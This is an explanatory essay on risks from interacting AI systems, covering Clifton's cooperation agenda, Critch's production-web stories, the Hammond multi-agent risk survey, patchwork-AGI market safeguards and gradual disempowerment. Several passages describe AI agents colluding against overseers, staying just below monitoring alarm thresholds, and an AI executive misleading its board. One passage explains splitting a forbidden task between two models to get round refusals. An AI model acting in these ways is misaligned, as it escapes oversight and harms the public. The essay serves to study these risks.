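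Much of the agenda comes from the study of war. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon gave three reasons why rational states might fight even though war harms both: they cannot divide what they are fighting over, they cannot trust each other to keep a settlement, or each has private information about its own strength.

Clifton used an argument by another political scientist, Robert Powell, to show that indivisible prizes are a weak reason for war. Suppose two countries each value an island at 100, a war would do 20 worth of damage to each, and both agree that the first country would win 60% of the time. War is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40 to the first country and 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20 to the second. If they instead run the war in a simulator they both trust, and give the island to the simulated winner, they have the same chances of getting it and avoid the damage. The simulation is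 then worth 60 to the first country and 40 to the second.

This works only if the loser hands over the island and both countries agree about the odds. Private information makes agreement difficult. Suppose the island is worth 100, either country might have secret weapons, and a country that has them expects a 70% chance of winning. If war costs 10, it will reject any settlement worth less than 70 − 10 = 60. A mediator who can't tell which countries have secret weapons must offer 60 to both, which adds up to more than the island is worth. If war costs 20, offering 50 to each is enough. Clifton cites a more general result that, under certain assumptions, a peaceful settlement exists only if war is costly enough. AI that made wars less costly could therefore make them harder to avoid.

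### Promises and threats

AIs might be much better than people at making promises that others can believe. They might read one another's code, alter themselves so they cannot break a promise, or build successors that will keep it. Clifton cites a program that Moshe Tennenholtz described in 2004, which cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two fishing companies using it would each earn 3 without needing a court.

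The ability to make firm commitments can also cause disasters. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. In Clifton's version, a driver gets 1 point for making the other swerve, −1 for swerving alone, 0 if both swerve, and −10 for a crash. If each driver refuses to swerve 10% of the time, swerving and going straight are equally good choices, and they crash in one game out of a hundred. But a driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window forces the other to swerve. Each driver wants to do this first, and if both do it at the same moment, they are certain to crash. AIs could also race to commit themselves to carrying out threats. Seeing one another's commitments in time might help them avoid this. However, greater openness would also give them more reason to make such commitments, because a commitment can only influence an opponent who sees it.

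Clifton suggested that an AI could make a more careful commitment, to carry out its threat only if the other side rejects a certain division of the prize. Both sides would prefer this to the risk of conflict, but it fails if they disagree about which division is fair.

The agenda's most unusual proposal is the "surrogate goal", which Clifton credits to Tobias Baumann. Suppose a criminal's AI threatens to destroy a hospital's patient records. If the hospital pays, it loses 5 and the criminal gains 5. If it refuses and the criminal attacks, the hospital loses 10 and the criminal loses 2, because the attack takes effort and brings in nothing. A criminal who can't make binding commitments has no reason to attack after a refusal, so the hospital should refuse. But if the criminal can make them, it may already have committed to attacking if the hospital refuses.

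To limit the damage, the hospital's AI could protect a worthless file as if it mattered as much as the records. If the file is slightly easier to attack, the criminal will threaten the file instead of the records. The hospital may still pay, but if it refuses and the criminal carries out the threat, no patient is harmed. The plan works only if the criminal believes that the AI would pay to save the file. The criminal would find that hard to believe of a human hospital manager, but might find it easier to believe of an AI whose code they can read.

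Clifton knew that his research could backfire. A better understanding of commitment might make threats more effective, and he noted the criticism that some Cold War strategists' idealised models of rational behaviour did more harm than good.

### Counting the people as well as the AIs

In June 2020, Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* examined how different kinds of technical research might affect humanity's survival. It introduced the idea of "prepotent" AI. On a web page about the report, also titled *ARCHES*, Critch describes this as AI that transforms the world and that people could not switch off, or only with great difficulty, even if they worked together. Prepotent AI need not be as intelligent as a human. A worldwide network of simple trading programs would qualify if people depended on it too much to turn it off.

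They also classified situations by the number of people and the number of AIs. A driver with one self-driving car is in a "single/single" situation, and a farmer with a fleet of robots is in a "single/multi" one. A town council that shares one AI adviser is in a "multi/single" situation, where the AI has to serve people who disagree. The two fishing companies are in a "multi/multi" situation. Most alignment research was about single/single situations.

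In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (November 2020), Critch used this classification to give ten research fields scores out of ten, which he called entirely subjective.

| Field | People/AIs | Usefulness for human survival | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | multi/multi | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| Interpretability | single/single | 8 | 6 | 6 |
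| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | multi/single | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Fairness | multi/single | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Human-robot interaction | single/single | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Avoiding side effects | single/single | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Agent foundations | zero/single | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | zero/multi | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | zero/single | 1 | 4 | 3 |
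| Preference learning | single/single | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Preference learning, which Christiano and Leike had made central to alignment, shares last place in Critch's scores, with 1 out of 10. Critch expected companies to use it mainly to model their customers well enough to sell them things. He also thought that progress in alignment would bring powerful AI into use sooner and leave governments less time to agree on treaties. Someone who expected one AI to take over the world would probably score research on what people want higher. Critch wrote that about half his motivation for the post came from concern that research on one person and one AI would not be enough, so his picture of the future influenced the scores.

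Although he expected many AIs, his scores depended more on how many people a field involved than on how many AIs. The three fields that involve several people scored between 6 and 8, while the six with a single AI and at most one person averaged 3.8. Multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error alongside one another, got only 2 because he expected companies to use it to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines. He gave interpretability 8, although researchers usually practise it on one model at a time, because he thought institutions that can understand one another's AIs will find it easier to cooperate.

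Critch's reasoning about governments helps explain this. A government can hardly demand something that companies can plausibly call impossible. A company can dismiss a demand for fair AI decisions as unreasonable if a method for making them is ten years away, but not as easily if computer scientists have already published one. He therefore wanted researchers to work out what society would demand over the next 10 to 30 years and start solving those problems early.

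He still thought theories of the individual agent were useful, because society will contain so many agents. Suppose people carry out a risky operation with AI a million times, and the risks are independent. To be even 55% sure that none of these operations causes a catastrophe, they need to be about 99.99994% sure that each one is safe. This is a reason to make individual AIs extremely reliable as well as to study how they interact. It also partly explains why agent foundations got the highest score for educational value.

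### The production web

Readers of the ranking wanted to know what kind of disaster Critch had in mind. He answered in March 2021 with *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a set of stories in which humanity dies out without any single person or AI causing it.

In the main story, several companies sell software that helps managers make decisions. It works so well that managers let it run their staff, and firms that refuse to use it fall behind. The most automated firms make deals faster than the rest and increasingly trade with one another. Together they come to supply materials, electricity, buildings and robots, forming a "production web" that needs nothing from other firms. The automated firms replace their workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

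For a long time people have little to complain about, because goods are plentiful and cheap. Regulators can't keep track of the deals, and lawyers can't easily show harm to consumers. In one version, countries with strict rules either relax them or lose business to countries with looser ones. By the time people realise that the firms are not working towards human survival, they depend on the firms too much to stop them. The factories gradually use up or ruin farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

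Critch then described other versions, including one in which the software replaces engineers before managers and another in which the banks automate themselves instead of being bypassed. The ending is the same each time, because competition to produce more continues no matter who takes each step. He compared this to friends walking to a restaurant. Different people lead at different times, and someone who wanders off will soon catch up, so it may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member.

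He told a faster story about war, in which two countries set up systems to detect an attack and retaliate automatically, one system malfunctions, and everyone dies. Putting people in charge of the retaliation doesn't help if they have orders to act on the system's warnings. Better detectors would reduce the risk, but so would a relationship in which neither country relied on threats of annihilation.

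Critch thought people should give each AI strong preferences against harming humanity and also reduce the pressure to compete. He complained that few researchers both worried about extinction and studied group behaviour in technical detail.

In the story, a large part of the economy always moves to the most efficient method. One reader, who asks everyone they mentor to study the post, called this assumption its main weakness. Large firms can stay inefficient for years, and customers can refuse to deal with machines. Another reader thought the biggest dangers do come from AIs with bad goals, and called the post a distraction from them.

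### Would aligned AIs solve the problem for us?

The main objection to Critch's ranking, which Christiano raised in the comments on Critch's post, is that people could use aligned AIs to solve their cooperation problems. Christiano thought it plausible that AIs would become much more competent than people while trying to do things that nobody wants. That danger shrinks if developers can control what their AIs try to do. Firms and governments could then use the same methods to build AIs that serve them, and AIs that represent individuals could take part in markets and democracies. Aligned AIs might also "help us negotiate or draft agreements".

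In the bay, each company's AI could warn its owner that both companies were about to earn 1, and then draft the contract with the fine of 3. This is a good answer if a court will enforce the contract. If North and South are rival states, their AIs can write an excellent treaty, but each state will still gain 2 by breaking it unless someone makes it binding. Christiano's side can reply that aligned AIs could also invent ways to make agreements binding, and might do it better than today's researchers.

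The objection also exposes a gap in the production web scenario. If each firm's AI really served its shareholders, it would presumably tell them that the factories were using up their oxygen. Looking after people also need not make a firm uncompetitive. Suppose most firms reinvest 99% of their income, while one reinvests 95% and spends the rest on human welfare. By the time the others have grown 10,000-fold, it will have grown about 6,900-fold, so it will have lost ground but still be enormous.

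A defender of the story can say that alignment is a matter of degree. Suppose an AI chief executive meets its board every week to check that it is still doing what they want. The meetings slow the firm down, so the board drops them when rival firms drop theirs. The AI warns that it will understand the board's wishes less well, but it obeys. Every board would prefer that all the firms kept their meetings, just as each fishing company would prefer that both held back. But an AI that keeps its board content while leading it towards disaster is what many alignment researchers mean by a misaligned AI.

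The disagreement is therefore partly about words. Soon after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which he described as similar in many ways to Critch's and presented as a failure of alignment. Whatever they call the failure, researchers still have to choose between making AIs more faithful to their owners and making it easier for owners to reach agreements.

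Critch replied to Christiano that giving everyone a more powerful and obedient assistant amplifies what each person already wants. This doesn't automatically make society healthier, and might bring a destructive outcome sooner. He wanted AIs that fit into society, meaning outsiders could see what they were doing and whether it was fair. Otherwise, he thought, people would fight over them. He wrote that the largest share of his probability of an existential disaster came from problems other than individual AIs having the wrong goals.

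Critch and Christiano also disagreed about how companies decide when to release a product. Suppose a company scores a new AI out of ten for reliability and speed. Critch thought that companies, roughly speaking, wait until reliability reaches a fixed level, such as 7. Research that makes reliability easier to achieve then brings the release forward, but people still get a product that scores 7 for reliability. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies add up several qualities. If the company requires a total of 14, the same research might lead it to release an AI that scores 8 for reliability and 6 for speed, instead of one that scores 7 for both.

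The chatbots developed through preference learning support part of each view, because they gave companies something to sell, as Critch expected, but also gave people a better product.

Other commenters looked for a middle position. Nisan suggested that an AI may have to be good at doing what one person wants before it can help two people write a contract. Sammy Martin asked why researchers should rely entirely on alignment when the alternative was relatively neglected. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, argued that priorities should depend on how difficult each problem is and which one people are likely to solve anyway. She added that if alignment is flawed, it might be better for AIs to be bad at coordinating with one another.

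### Cooperative AI

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, who wrote *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), wanted AIs to become good at cooperating. They argued that the field had mostly tried to make individual agents more intelligent, and proposed that it also study how groups find ways to make all their members better off. This included groups of people, because AI can help people cooperate, for example by translating languages or helping a committee reach a decision. They described four abilities that cooperation requires and illustrated them with examples from traffic and pandemics.

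| Ability | On the road | In a pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | A car recognises that a pedestrian looking at a phone may not have seen it | Governments understand one another well enough to agree on a fair division of costs |
| Communication | A car warns those behind it about debris | A country reports an outbreak honestly |
| Commitment | A driver lets another car into the lane, trusting it to move on | Countries keep a promise to share supplies when they are short themselves |
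| Institutions | A city sets a fair charge for driving at busy times | An international body pools supplies and shares data |

The AIs of North and South need understanding to see that both owners would prefer to hold back, and communication to propose doing so. They also need to make promises that the other can trust, or to have an institution, such as a court, that fines anyone who cheats.

Dafoe and colleagues warned that studying agents with identical goals would not be enough. An AI with exactly the same goals as its partner has no reason to lie or break a promise, but most dealings between people involve both shared and conflicting interests. In the Berkeley team's office-supplies game, the human and the robot were rewarded for the same thing, so their interests never conflicted.

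Critch praised the paper as the kind of work he wanted more of. He noted that its authors, apart from Dafoe, came from DeepMind and had strong backgrounds in multi-agent learning. One of them, Joel Leibo, was not on the company's safety team.

### When cooperation is the danger

Skills that help AIs cooperate with each other can also help them cooperate against people. FairBots acting for two power stations might keep electricity expensive, and the AIs of North and South could do the same with the price of fish. The table of profits didn't show this because it included only the two companies, not their customers. In the story that gave the prisoner's dilemma its name, the two suspects do best if both stay silent, but the public may be better off if they betray each other.

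Dafoe and colleagues acknowledged that agents can use cooperative skills to shut others out, and that some of these skills are closely related to coercion. The ability to make a credible promise, for example, is also the ability to make a credible threat. Critch feared that machines might become so much faster and better at cooperating with one another that they gradually left people out, and eventually replaced them. This was one reason he gave multi-agent reinforcement learning a low score.

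The worry applies especially to Drexler's plan, in which AI critics must not make deals with the AI designers whose work they check. A developer may therefore want an AI that cooperates readily with another company's AI but refuses to cooperate with a copy of itself. General skill at cooperation is not enough for an AI to distinguish these cases. Dafoe and colleagues wanted the new field to study such dangers from the start, but did not claim to know how to separate the useful skills from the harmful ones.

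### The three programmes in 2026

Cooperative AI has grown the most. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports the field, began with a $15 million commitment from Macroscopic Ventures, according to the grants website Granted AI. It has funded research and competitions. A 2023 contest used new scenarios for Melting Pot, DeepMind's set of tests, to see whether agents could bargain and cooperate with unfamiliar partners. The foundation reports that 117 teams submitted 672 entries, competing for prizes totaling $10,000.

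The foundation also supports doctoral students. *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 240 applications for 14 places, 35% more applications than in 2025. The field now trains people to detect unwanted cooperation between AI agents as well as to encourage useful cooperation. One of the new fellows will study the circuits inside AI models that let agents coordinate secretly, and another will build a test environment with decoy agents that look for collusion.

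In June 2026 the foundation joined Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency in offering up to $10 million for research on the safety of interacting AIs, with support from Google.org. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) acknowledges that the company had spent the past decade on individual models. The company had left structural risks to others in its 2025 safety plan, but a year later it was helping to fund outside research on such problems.

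The funders describe the problem in terms close to Critch and Krueger's. *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the foundation's page about the call, says that one actor usually still directs all the agents in a team, but that agents belonging to different actors are beginning to meet on shared systems. Critch and Krueger called these situations "multi/multi" in 2020. Critch had predicted that multi-agent reinforcement learning would not be neglected at all by 2030, because training agents together gives learning algorithms useful practice. He doubted, however, that the field would become more concerned with society. In *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026), the foundation expects market forces to solve some of the problems but not others.

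The Center on Long-Term Risk remains much smaller. In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, it said it hoped to raise $400,000 to complete its 2026 budget. Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025, and under its *2025 Plans* the Center moved most of its research effort to experiments with language models. It still works on failures of cooperation between AIs, and also on tendencies within individual AIs that could cause great harm.

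The Center on Long-Term Risk says that Clifton's agenda still influences its priorities, especially its work on "safe Pareto improvements". These are changes to how AIs bargain for their owners that leave no owner worse off, however the bargaining turns out. Surrogate goals are an early example. The hospital would lose a worthless file instead of its patients' records, and the criminal would be no worse off.

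## Why is a group of AI systems now treated as a risk of its own?

In 2020, Clifton, Critch and Dafoe were writing mostly about AIs that nobody had built. By February 2025, when the Cooperative AI Foundation published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, small groups of AI agents were already trading million-dollar assets and recommending actions to commanders in battle. Developers still tested their models one at a time, so Lewis Hammond and 43 co-authors, including Clifton, wrote the survey to describe dangers that such tests would miss. They left out any risk that could arise in much the same way from a single AI.

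### Three ways for a group to fail

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

| Failure | Agents' goals | Do people want cooperation? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | Yes | Two self-driving cars try to let an ambulance through, but one pulls left and the other pulls right |
| Conflict | Partly different | Yes | AI assistants reserve every table in town so that their owners can decide later where to eat |
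| Collusion | Usually different | No | Pricing programs at rival petrol stations keep prices high |

The ambulance example comes from a test that paired a language model that had learned American driving rules with one that had learned Indian rules. The pair blocked the road in 31 of 40 simulations. Each model's rule works well in its own country, so testing either model there would have revealed no problem.

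Many German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms from 2017, and this raised margins over wholesale prices by 28% in markets with two competitors. Nobody has to program these algorithms to collude, because each can learn from experience that undercutting a competitor isn't profitable.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AIs get better at communicating. But conflict and collusion could get worse, because a more capable agent is better at serving its own side at the expense of others.

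### What makes these failures more likely

The survey lists seven risk factors. Two of them, private information and the difficulty of making promises and threats that others believe, were already central to Clifton's agenda. The Soviet Union made a believable threat with "Dead Hand", a system built to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders could no longer order one. The threat was believable because the system was hard to stop, which also made any malfunction more dangerous.

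Agents that react to one another can also become unstable. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept raising their prices in response to each other until a biology textbook was listed at $24 million. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, and high-speed trading programs made the fall worse.

Groups also create new security problems. An attacker can split a forbidden task between two AIs, giving the difficult but harmless parts to a capable model that refuses harmful requests and the easy but harmful parts to a weaker model that doesn't.

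Network effects arise from the way agents are connected. If each agent in a chain passes on 99% of its instructions correctly, about 90% will still be correct after ten agents and about 37% after a hundred. The connections can also change, because agents may find other agents faster and cheaper to deal with than people, and so gradually move to the centre of a network that people designed for themselves. A developer that updates one model might accidentally cut off a huge number of services that depend on it. Inspecting the parts separately may not reveal which matter most. In an electricity grid, for example, the line whose failure would cause a blackout isn't necessarily the largest or busiest.

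Selection pressures determine which kinds of agent survive. Developers favour some behaviours in training, and then customers, companies and regulators choose which models stay in use. Suppose a trading agent can take an action that costs its owner $1 and a rival $3. An agent rewarded for profit will not take it, but one rewarded for beating the rival will, because it gains $2 relative to the rival. If developers keep the agents that beat their rivals and discard the rest, this kind of spite can spread without anyone wanting it.

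Competing agents also learn skills by exploiting one another's weaknesses and forcing one another to improve, which is how programs became superhuman at Go. Outside board games, they might learn manipulation. Language models may also pick up bad habits from human writing, such as being vengeful or wrongly assuming that one side can gain only if the other loses. Hammond and colleagues suggest training agents in situations that reward cooperation, and testing them with many different partners.

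Emergent agency is when a group has abilities or goals that none of its members has. For example, a termite colony can build a mound that no single termite could. Similarly, three AI tools might together design a dangerous chemical if one plans research, another predicts the properties of molecules and a third works out how to make them.

Goals are harder to identify. The moderation programs on a social network might together shift users' political views, even if each program only removed posts that people disliked. Hammond and colleagues would say that such a group has a goal if assuming one helps to predict what the group does. This test is sensible but loose. Rohin Shah's objection that any behaviour can be described as maximising something applies to groups as well as single agents, so a proposed goal would have to predict behaviour that nobody had yet seen.

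Hammond and colleagues admit this part of their survey is speculative. It covers the only risk factor for which they have no case study, and they know of no group of advanced AI agents that has developed a clearly dangerous goal of its own.

### The economics of a patchwork

In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind based a scenario on emergent abilities. They think a patchwork AGI could form from specialised agents, mainly because such agents are cheaper.

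A company that processes invoices might choose between a frontier model that costs $1 per invoice and gets 99% right, and a small specialised model that costs 5 cents and gets 97% right. If each mistake costs $10 to fix, the average total cost per invoice is $1.10 with the frontier model and 35 cents with the specialised one. If many companies face choices like this, they will create a market for specialised models and for programs that send each task to a suitable agent.

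A patchwork would form faster if agents could work together more easily. Shared standards, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, make it easier to connect agents to tools and to one another. The patchwork might gain skills gradually, or suddenly when someone releases a better program for dividing up work. It could also include people, if the agents set the objectives and hired humans for narrow jobs such as moving physical objects.

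Because a patchwork AGI might have no clear moment of arrival, Tomašev and colleagues would also track how fast groups' abilities are growing and how often new partnerships between agents produce new abilities. This could be difficult because agents can copy themselves, create helpers and disappear, so it is hard to tell which agents belong to a group.

### A market with four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues want AI agents to work in a virtual agent economy, a market where agents buy and sell services under rules designed for safety. Monitored gates would separate this market from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. The researchers propose four layers of defence and acknowledge that each has weaknesses.

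| Layer | Examples | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | A legal owner for every agent; deposits that agents lose if they misbehave; automatic pauses when activity surges | The market is useful only if agents can affect the outside world, and every gate is a possible way out |
| Safety of each agent | Alignment training; resistance to manipulation; a reliable off switch | Safety checks cost money, so careless agents may undercut careful ones |
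| Monitoring | Trained human overseers; constant test attacks; searches for tightly connected groups | Agents may learn to stay just below the level that sets off an alarm |
| Regulation | Legal liability; insurance; limits on how much computing power one group can gather | Whoever captures the central authorities could switch off the safeguards or misuse them |

Some of the rules would work through prices. An agent that fills a shared database with text that repeats what is already there makes searching slower and less accurate for everyone else. The market could charge a high fee for text that is 95% redundant and a low one for new information that others can verify. A small tax on every transaction would discourage agents from bombarding one another with offers.

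Tomašev and colleagues, like Drexler, think many agents whose dealings people can inspect might be easier to govern than a single opaque one. This advantage disappears if agents trade outside the market. A company that can run its agents more cheaply elsewhere has little reason to join it, so the plan probably depends on regulators requiring companies to take part.

### Could one model absorb the specialists?

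When Tomašev and colleagues wrote their paper, most models could not reliably finish programming tasks that take a person three hours. A year later, the strongest models often finish tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. This progress strengthens Shah's objection to Drexler that a single system would eventually replace the separate services.

Tomašev and colleagues answer that specialised models may still be slightly cheaper even if frontier models become much cheaper. But a lower price may not be enough to keep a specialised model in use. If the price of both invoice models falls sixteenfold, the frontier model will cost about 6 cents per invoice and the specialist about a third of a cent. With the cost of fixing mistakes included, the company will pay 16 cents per invoice with the frontier model and 30 cents with the specialist, so it should replace the specialist even though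 the specialist is still far cheaper to run.

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, offer a mathematical argument for specialists. They reason that a single model has to compromise between unrelated tasks, and that it needs far more data because it is learning one large problem instead of several small ones. In their simplified formulas, error shrinks in proportion to

N^(−1/D) for a single model and N^(−1/d) for a group of specialists

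where N is the number of training examples, D is the number of dimensions of the whole problem, and d is the number for the hardest specialist task. If D is 10 and d is 2, a thousand times more data halves the single model's error but divides the specialists' error by about 32.

The comparison assumes that something sends nearly every task to the right specialist, and that the single model does not use the structure of the problem. Large models learn much structure, and many contain specialised parts with a mechanism that selects between them. The argument therefore supports specialisation more than it supports separate agents.

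A stronger answer from Tomašev and colleagues is that their framework would be useful either way. If several companies build AGIs, those AGIs will also trade, compete and make deals. Someone will need to govern these interactions even if no specialists are left.

### Many copies of one model

A company that replaces its specialists with one general model may still run a thousand copies of it. Neither of the older pictures fits this arrangement well. The copies share one system's strengths and faults, but they have different instructions and information, and they can misunderstand or obstruct one another like members of a society.

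Only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, but running another copy of a trained model is cheap. Hammond and colleagues therefore expect a small number of similar models to power a great many agents. If a model has a weakness, all the agents that use it may fail in the same way at the same time.

This matters most when AIs check one another's work, as the critics in Drexler's footbridge project would. If two checkers each miss 10% of the faults in a program, independently of each other, both will miss only 1% of them (0.1 × 0.1). If the checkers are identical and see the same evidence, they may miss the same 10%, in which case the second check finds no additional faults.

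Copies with different instructions would probably do better than that, but adding more of them helps only up to a point. Let b be the share of faults that no copy can see, and q the chance that a copy misses any other fault. If the copies are otherwise independent, the share that n of them all miss is

b + (1 − b)qⁿ

With b at 5% and q at about 5.3%, one copy misses 10% of faults, two copies miss 5.3%, and a thousand copies still miss 5%. A less capable checker with different weaknesses would help more than extra copies. If it missed 20% of faults independently of the first, only 2% would get past both. But a checker from another company may not be different enough, because developers train their models on much of the same data and sometimes on one another's output.

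Shared weaknesses also threaten the four layers of defence. Tomašev and colleagues expect the layers to give good protection if they mostly fail independently. If each layer independently stopped 90% of attacks, only one in 10,000 would get through all four. But the plan uses AIs to judge whether agents have kept their contracts, to monitor the market and to carry out test attacks. If one model did all these jobs, an attack that fooled it could pass several layers at once. Tomašev and colleagues mention that agents may be copies of one model, but treat this as an advantage because copies are less likely to work at cross purposes.

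Copies may also be good at predicting one another, which would help them both cooperate on a task and collude against an overseer. But a developer who finds a fault in the model can correct it in every copy. Hammond and colleagues recommend using a variety of models, releasing updates gradually and watching for agents that behave alike. They give no measurements of how often copies fail together, so their survey gives reason to worry but doesn't show how much.

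### Losing influence without a takeover

AIs might also leave people powerless without malfunctioning or conspiring. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because all three need human labour and thought to function. The paper argues that most people underestimate how much this dependence matters, because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

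In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of the economy's output for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. Companies pay people to work and compete to sell them things. If AI does the work, most people lose their wages, and companies lose much of their reason to please consumers. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies needs its citizens' cooperation less. Companies that gain from the change can use some of their profits to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse.

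People may find this hard to stop even if they see it coming. A firm that insists on human decisions will lose business to one that doesn't. Young people will hesitate to spend years learning a skill that AI may soon have, so human workers may become less capable even before AI replaces them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may become richer while controlling a shrinking part of the economy. If they start by controlling all of it, and their income doubles while the economy grows a hundredfold, their share falls to 2%. In absolute disempowerment, AI operations outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think disempowerment could end in human extinction, and that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it.

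The argument resembles Critch's story of the production web, and David Krueger, who wrote *ARCHES* with Critch, is one of the co-authors. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a similar trap, in which people could still switch the AIs off but would lose their livelihoods if they did. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, predicts an earlier stage, in which workers compete with people who have AI assistants before they compete with AIs that work alone.

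### Who would own everything?

The essay *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* objects that people can have power without wages. Some people own shares, land and data centres, and if AIs own nothing, the income from that property will go to humans. Even if AIs earned money, governments could tax more than half of it and give it to people. The essay expects wealth and power to become extremely concentrated, which would be bad for everyone who lives by working, but does not expect humanity as a whole to lose control.

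The essay also gives reasons to doubt that Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies would lose their power if their AIs told them the truth. They would have a strong reason to avoid ruin, only a few dozen people would need to agree, and they would deal with one another repeatedly. The essay's guess is that a future in which everybody loses power despite technically aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

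A defender of Kulveit and colleagues can answer that owning a company does not mean controlling it. Most shareholders already know little about what their companies do, and they would know less if AIs ran them. The dispute also depends on what "aligned" means. Most AIs will work for companies and governments, so an AI could do exactly what its employer wanted and still weaken the public's influence.

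The essay describes how a broader loss of power might happen. People choose AIs that flatter them and play down distant dangers, companies supply what customers want, and those who prefer the truth become a shrinking minority. This is fairly plausible for the public, but it is harder to believe that every leader and major shareholder would make the same choice, since a few who kept truthful advisers could protect their own position.

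In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that people would fight back. He complains that gradual scenarios contain many feedback loops that make matters worse and none that slow them down. Real societies argue about new technologies, organise against them and sometimes change course. People's expectations also affect what happens. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean an upheaval that people cause because they expect advanced AI, which could happen before such AI exists.

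Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect people who resist to lose ground to people who don't. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that events would unfold so smoothly. His argument is less reassuring about the outcome, because a violent struggle over AI could also be a disaster.

Handing decisions to AI might also be an improvement. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* compares keeping humans in charge of big decisions to putting a ten-year-old in charge of them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems, much as a patient can choose an operation without directing the surgeon. The surgeon comparison works as long as patients can refuse the operation, change surgeons and find out whether it succeeded. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people would gradually lose the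 equivalent abilities in dealing with AI.

### A new category and an old priority

Institutions have begun to treat groups of AIs as a separate subject. The AI Risk Repository, a database kept by MIT researchers, added a category for multi-agent risks. In early 2025 Hammond and colleagues cited existing funding for the subject from the US National Science Foundation, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and their own foundation. They also proposed that government AI safety institutes help rival companies test their agents together. Google DeepMind researchers published the patchwork paper in the same year as the company's safety plan and six months before the company joined the $10 million funding call.

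All this is good evidence that the subject has become respectable, but weaker evidence that the danger is large. Several of the main works also share contributors. Jan Kulveit led *Gradual Disempowerment* and contributed to the Hammond survey, as did Matija Franklin and Sébastien Krier, two of the five people who wrote the patchwork paper. The agreement among the three works is therefore less independent than it might seem.

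Some writers accept that the new risks are real but still think aligning individual models should come first. *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai* divides the future into two phases. In the first, people have to solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse. Gradual disempowerment belongs to the second, which people reach only if they succeed in the first. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* goes further and suggests postponing most work on the problem, because a slow danger gives people time to study it as it develops, and they could have powerful AI to help them.

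The case for postponing work on groups is weaker if "gradual" means only a few years, as *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai* warns it might. New laws, testing arrangements and market rules can easily take that long to set up. But neglecting individual models to work on groups would be no safer, because even the market that Tomašev and colleagues propose depends on reliable ways to align and test a single AI.

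## What have experiments with groups of AI agents found?

Testing agents individually would be enough if the results predicted how they would behave in a group. Researchers can check this by giving the same job to one agent and to a team running on the same model, or by grouping agents that work well alone. Single-agent tests would have predicted some of the failures found in these experiments, but would have shown almost no sign of others.

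### Ambulances and news stories

In the ambulance test from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, both drivers were copies of GPT-3.5, and another model described each simulated road scene to them in words. When one copy had extra training in American driving rules and the other in Indian rules, the pair blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for two copies without that training. Testing either driver alone would not have revealed the problem, but anyone who compared the two sets of rules could have predicted it. Hammond and colleagues call this a simple experiment that may not reflect real driving, which involves complex sensors and continuous control.

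The ordinary copies probably did well because they had the same habits. Developers can use different models to avoid shared blind spots, but this result suggests they may then have to teach those models a common set of rules.

Another experiment in the survey imitated news sites that rewrite one another's stories. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 BuzzFeed articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles, such as humorous or aimed at teenagers, and answered the questions after each rewrite. It got about 96% right at first and under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

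Losing 6% of the remaining facts at each step would be enough to cause this decline, since 0.96 × 0.94⁸ is about 0.59. A tester who knew the chain's length could therefore have estimated the total loss by measuring one rewrite. The experiment used the same model at every step, so a single agent repeatedly revising its own article would probably lose facts in the same way.

### Teams of consultants and programmers

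In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026), Shen, Zhu and colleagues gave twelve jobs to single agents and to teams. In ten of the jobs, the agents acted as consultants writing a proposal for a client. The researchers took the clients' problems from cases in which American regulators had acted against companies. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits. In the real case, a lender had pursued higher profits by discriminating against borrowers.

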